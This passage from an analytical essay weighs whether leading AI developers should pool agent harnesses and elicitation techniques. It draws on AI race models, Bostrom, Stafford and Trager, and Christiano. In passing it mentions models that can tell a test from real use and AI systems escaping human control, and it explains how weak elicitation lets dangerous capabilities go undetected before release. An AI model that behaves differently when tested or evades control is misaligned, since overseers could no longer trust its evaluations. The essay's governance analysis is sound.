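| Sharing halves a 20-month lead | 10 months | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Elicitation techniques seem unlikely to halve the lead, because the leader keeps its better AI model and can use the new harness too. Losing a quarter of the lead seems more realistic, and even that raises the chance of disaster by 12.5 percentage points in the model.

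Sharing does no harm in this model if it reduces enmity by the same proportion as it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies, building trust and merging projects as ways to reduce enmity, but this is a suggestion about how people behave, which the mathematics doesn't establish. Engineers who maintain a harness library together might well come to trust each other more, but their employers would still be competing for the same customers.

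The model's results are stark because of its assumptions. It assumes a single race with one finish, which the more capable team is certain to win unless someone takes extra risks. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas many real customers pay for reliable and secure products. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out proliferation. These assumptions make it unsurprising that a smaller lead means less safety. The model is more useful for showing that a smaller lead would not matter if the lead was very large to begin with or the rivals don't mind much who wins.

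### Whose lead the pool would shrink

In the model, the leader responds only to the second-place team. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and the near followers are all further back. If a pool helped Moonshot gain on Google without overtaking OpenAI, the gap between first and second place would not change, and neither would the leader's level of safety.

By this reasoning, a pool of the three leaders could do more damage, because it would share techniques with the second team. But a closed pool like this also best limits proliferation. The two objections therefore support different memberships, and someone who uses both against the same pool should explain which one matters more there.

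Near followers matter again if some rivals are more hostile than others. Armstrong and colleagues assume equal hostility but mention that a refined model could vary it. The same calculation would then apply to each rival separately, and the leader would have to stay within the lowest limit. Another leader two months behind with a hostility of 0.2 would allow full precautions (0.2 / 0.2 = 1). A follower in a rival country, four months behind with a hostility of 0.8, would limit the leader to 50% (0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5). Helping that follower would make the leader less safe even if the follower stayed in third place. People who see AI as a contest between the United States and China may have something like this in mind.

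### What rivals learn about each other

Companies that test each other's models with the best available harnesses also learn how strong their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this knowledge can be dangerous. For two teams at maximum hostility, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
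|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners that a team with no information lacks. But when hostility is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, public knowledge of every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

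Adding teams can also make the race less safe. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's safety is the range of capabilities divided by the product of hostility and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a range of 1 and a hostility of 0.8, safety is 42% for three teams and 31% for four. A pool that turned a distant laggard into a serious contender could therefore increase the danger even if the leader kept its lead. However, elicitation techniques alone are unlikely to do that for a company with a weak model.

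Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed two of the model's assumptions, in work they summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. They let luck play a part, so the more capable team is more likely to win but not certain to. When luck matters enough, cutting corners improves a team's chances too little to justify the risk, and the race is perfectly safe whatever the teams know. As capability becomes more decisive, the race is at first most dangerous when teams know only their own capability. Public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous only when capability almost entirely determines the winner. Their result fits the fact that leading companies publish their AI models' scores and still invest in safety, which the original model has trouble explaining.

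Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the losing team's precautions affect the risk. A team that can cause a disaster even if it loses has more reason to be careful, but each team also gets less of the benefit of its own care, as with cutting carbon emissions. The second effect was stronger in the model, so total risk rose. They warn readers not to rely heavily on any one model, including theirs.

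Companies would probably learn little from joint testing about rivals' public models, which anyone can test, but they could learn a good deal about unreleased ones. That could calm or alarm a leading company, depending on what it had believed before. A company that wrongly thinks it is behind may take risks that an accurate test would show to be pointless.

### A lead as time for safety work

A leader may need its lead to finish safety work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers a safety method that developers can finish only after the rest of the AI is built, because the method depends on the details of that system. He supposes that designing and testing it takes six months. A leader eight months ahead could do this work and still be two months ahead. If shared techniques saved the nearest rival three months, the leader would be a month behind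 when it finished.

Safety measures can also reduce performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept that slowdown for a while, perhaps until it found a faster method or persuaded other countries to agree on rules. In a close race, a developer that accepted it would lose first place.

Followers matter more in this argument than in the model with one closest rival. Bostrom points out that a large group of developers near the frontier probably includes at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger group has more trouble agreeing to wait. Current estimates put near followers three to eight months behind. If the leader stopped for six months to do safety work, a pool would matter mainly for followers now seven or eight months behind, since the others could already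 overtake the leader.

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean publishing all relevant code, algorithms and insights as soon as practicable, which would leave computing power and data as the main differences between developers. Leaders who pooled only their elicitation techniques would also keep their private training methods and model weights, so pooling should shrink their lead by much less.

He also sees benefits in openness. Close competition makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize advanced AI, and he thinks openness about safety techniques is probably good for both present and future generations. Elicitation techniques don't fit neatly into his categories, because the same harness is used both to test safety and to improve a product. He also warns that open development in general may leave many AI systems with the same flaw, and sharing code carries that risk. If seven developers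 built their agents on one harness, a mistake in how it limits the agents' access to files could expose the customers of all seven.

### Sharing in return for restraint

Sharing can make the race closer, but a leader could also offer it in exchange for a rival staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such an agreement in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft marked as preliminary. In their model, a lagging country gives up one kind of dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

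Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal to stop racing where money fails. If the leader paid the laggard a lump sum, the laggard could take it and keep racing. If the leader made regular payments instead, it would have no reason to continue them once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader reneges, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can hold even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

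Whether a leader and a rival can reach an agreement depends partly on the size of the gap between them. When near-term advances are not very valuable, the leader can persuade the rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and coming first matters a great deal, the rival must be close enough to force the leader to offer a deal. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A pool that narrowed the gap could therefore make an agreement possible if the gap was very large, but prevent one if it was small. Nobody knows whether a gap of three to eight months between AI developers would be too large, too small or neither.

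For elicitation, a comparable deal might give a near follower harnesses for legal work or chemical engineering in return for a promise not to publish the weights of models that are good at hacking. The trade works only if the leaders can share useful tools without sharing dangerous ones. They could share a tool for reading contracts, but not a general method for keeping an agent on track through a long task, since that would also help with a long attack. Nuclear technology has the same problem. Stafford and Trager note the criticism that civilian nuclear help has encouraged the spread of weapons, but also that about forty countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have.

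A pool that gives techniques to every member unconditionally would get no restraint in return. The leaders would have to attach conditions and be willing to stop sharing, which would be awkward for a project that is also meant to satisfy competition authorities. Stafford and Trager also have governments in mind, and a government, unlike three companies, can commit all of a country's developers to an agreement.

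### Whether knowing more is worth going faster

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started the evaluation team that became METR, accepts that sharing speeds up AI development but thinks it is worthwhile. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he wanted that team to publish more, including its tasks, results and account of what AI agents do well and badly. He also wanted it to publish small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results.

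Christiano's main reason for favoring sharing information about capabilities is that people handle a danger better when they know how large it is. Developers who underestimate a model may protect it too weakly against theft, or assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities only once they hear of them. The people building AI as fast as they can already know roughly what it can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He estimates that sharing this information does five to ten times as much good as harm, but calls this a wild guess.

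He also argues that progress on agents now leaves less to be made later. If developers neglect harnesses while models get stronger, someone will eventually find the easy improvements and AI will advance suddenly. He estimates that each day of progress gained by improving agents today reduces later progress by half a day, and considers anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. A day of safety work is also worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the systems that worry them. Losing a day of safety work now and gaining half a day later therefore breaks even. At 0.9, each day lost would return 1.8 days' worth of work, and at zero it would return nothing.

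That calculation assumed that companies were spending very little on agents. As of late 2026, all three leaders sell coding agents and DeepSeek trains its models inside several harnesses, so fewer easy improvements are left to find early. The argument may still apply to specialized fields where nobody has built a good harness.

Christiano thinks that better agents could themselves be good for safety. An agent that works in steps people can read is easier to supervise than one large model that produces an answer in a single step, and a better harness lets developers reach a given ability with a weaker model. A reply to Christiano's post agreed that sharing was good overall but expected developers to train the agents' behavior into the models, where people can't read it. Guo and colleagues have since described developers doing this. For anyone worried about proliferation, reaching the same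 ability with a weaker model is also a drawback, because more companies have a weaker model.

His argument gives limited support to a pool. He discusses the speed of AI development as a whole and says little about who is ahead, so he doesn't answer the argument that a leader needs its lead. He wrote mainly about AI systems escaping human control, not about criminals using them. He also strongly discouraged improving agents for the sake of safety, and the design improvements he was willing to publish were small by-products of testing. A company could accept everything he says, publish its test results and still keep its best harness private.

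### What poor testing by followers costs

The strongest safety reason for helping followers is that they test powerful models with whatever techniques they have, then release them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to take precautions when their models reach certain levels of danger. Amazon and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among them, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were not. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that such promises rely on accurate evaluations.

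Suppose a near follower has decided not to publish a model's weights if the model succeeds in more than 40% of its hacking tests. The model scores 30% in the follower's own harness, so the company publishes the weights. Six months later someone builds a better harness, and the model scores 45%. The follower kept its promise, but the dangerous model is already on thousands of computers. If the follower had used the leaders' harness, it would have known the model was over the limit before publishing it.

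This benefit depends on the follower having a rule and obeying it. A company that would publish its model regardless of the score gains a better harness from the pool without improving safety. The benefit also depends on which attackers the tester has in mind. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ widely in how well they can elicit a model's abilities. A company worried about amateurs can test with public harnesses, because amateurs will use them too. It needs techniques as good as the leaders' only if it fears attackers about as skilled as the leaders' staff.

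Followers can get some of this benefit without receiving dangerous tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can also make a model look better than it is, when testers tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score. It calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and a follower can avoid it by reading the advice. Leaders could also tell followers how much good elicitation usually adds to a score. In the example, telling the follower to allow for fifteen extra points would have been enough, but real gains vary so much between models and tasks that a single figure could be badly wrong.

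A more reliable solution would be for a government institute or an independent auditor to hold the leaders' hacking harness, run the follower's model in it before release and report only the score. The follower would learn whether its model was too dangerous to publish without learning how to make it dangerous. But it would have to trust the tester with an unreleased model, which a Chinese company may refuse to do if the tester is American. The tester would also need time to adapt the harness to a model it wasn't built for. Both problems seem easier to manage than getting the harness back from every company that has a copy.
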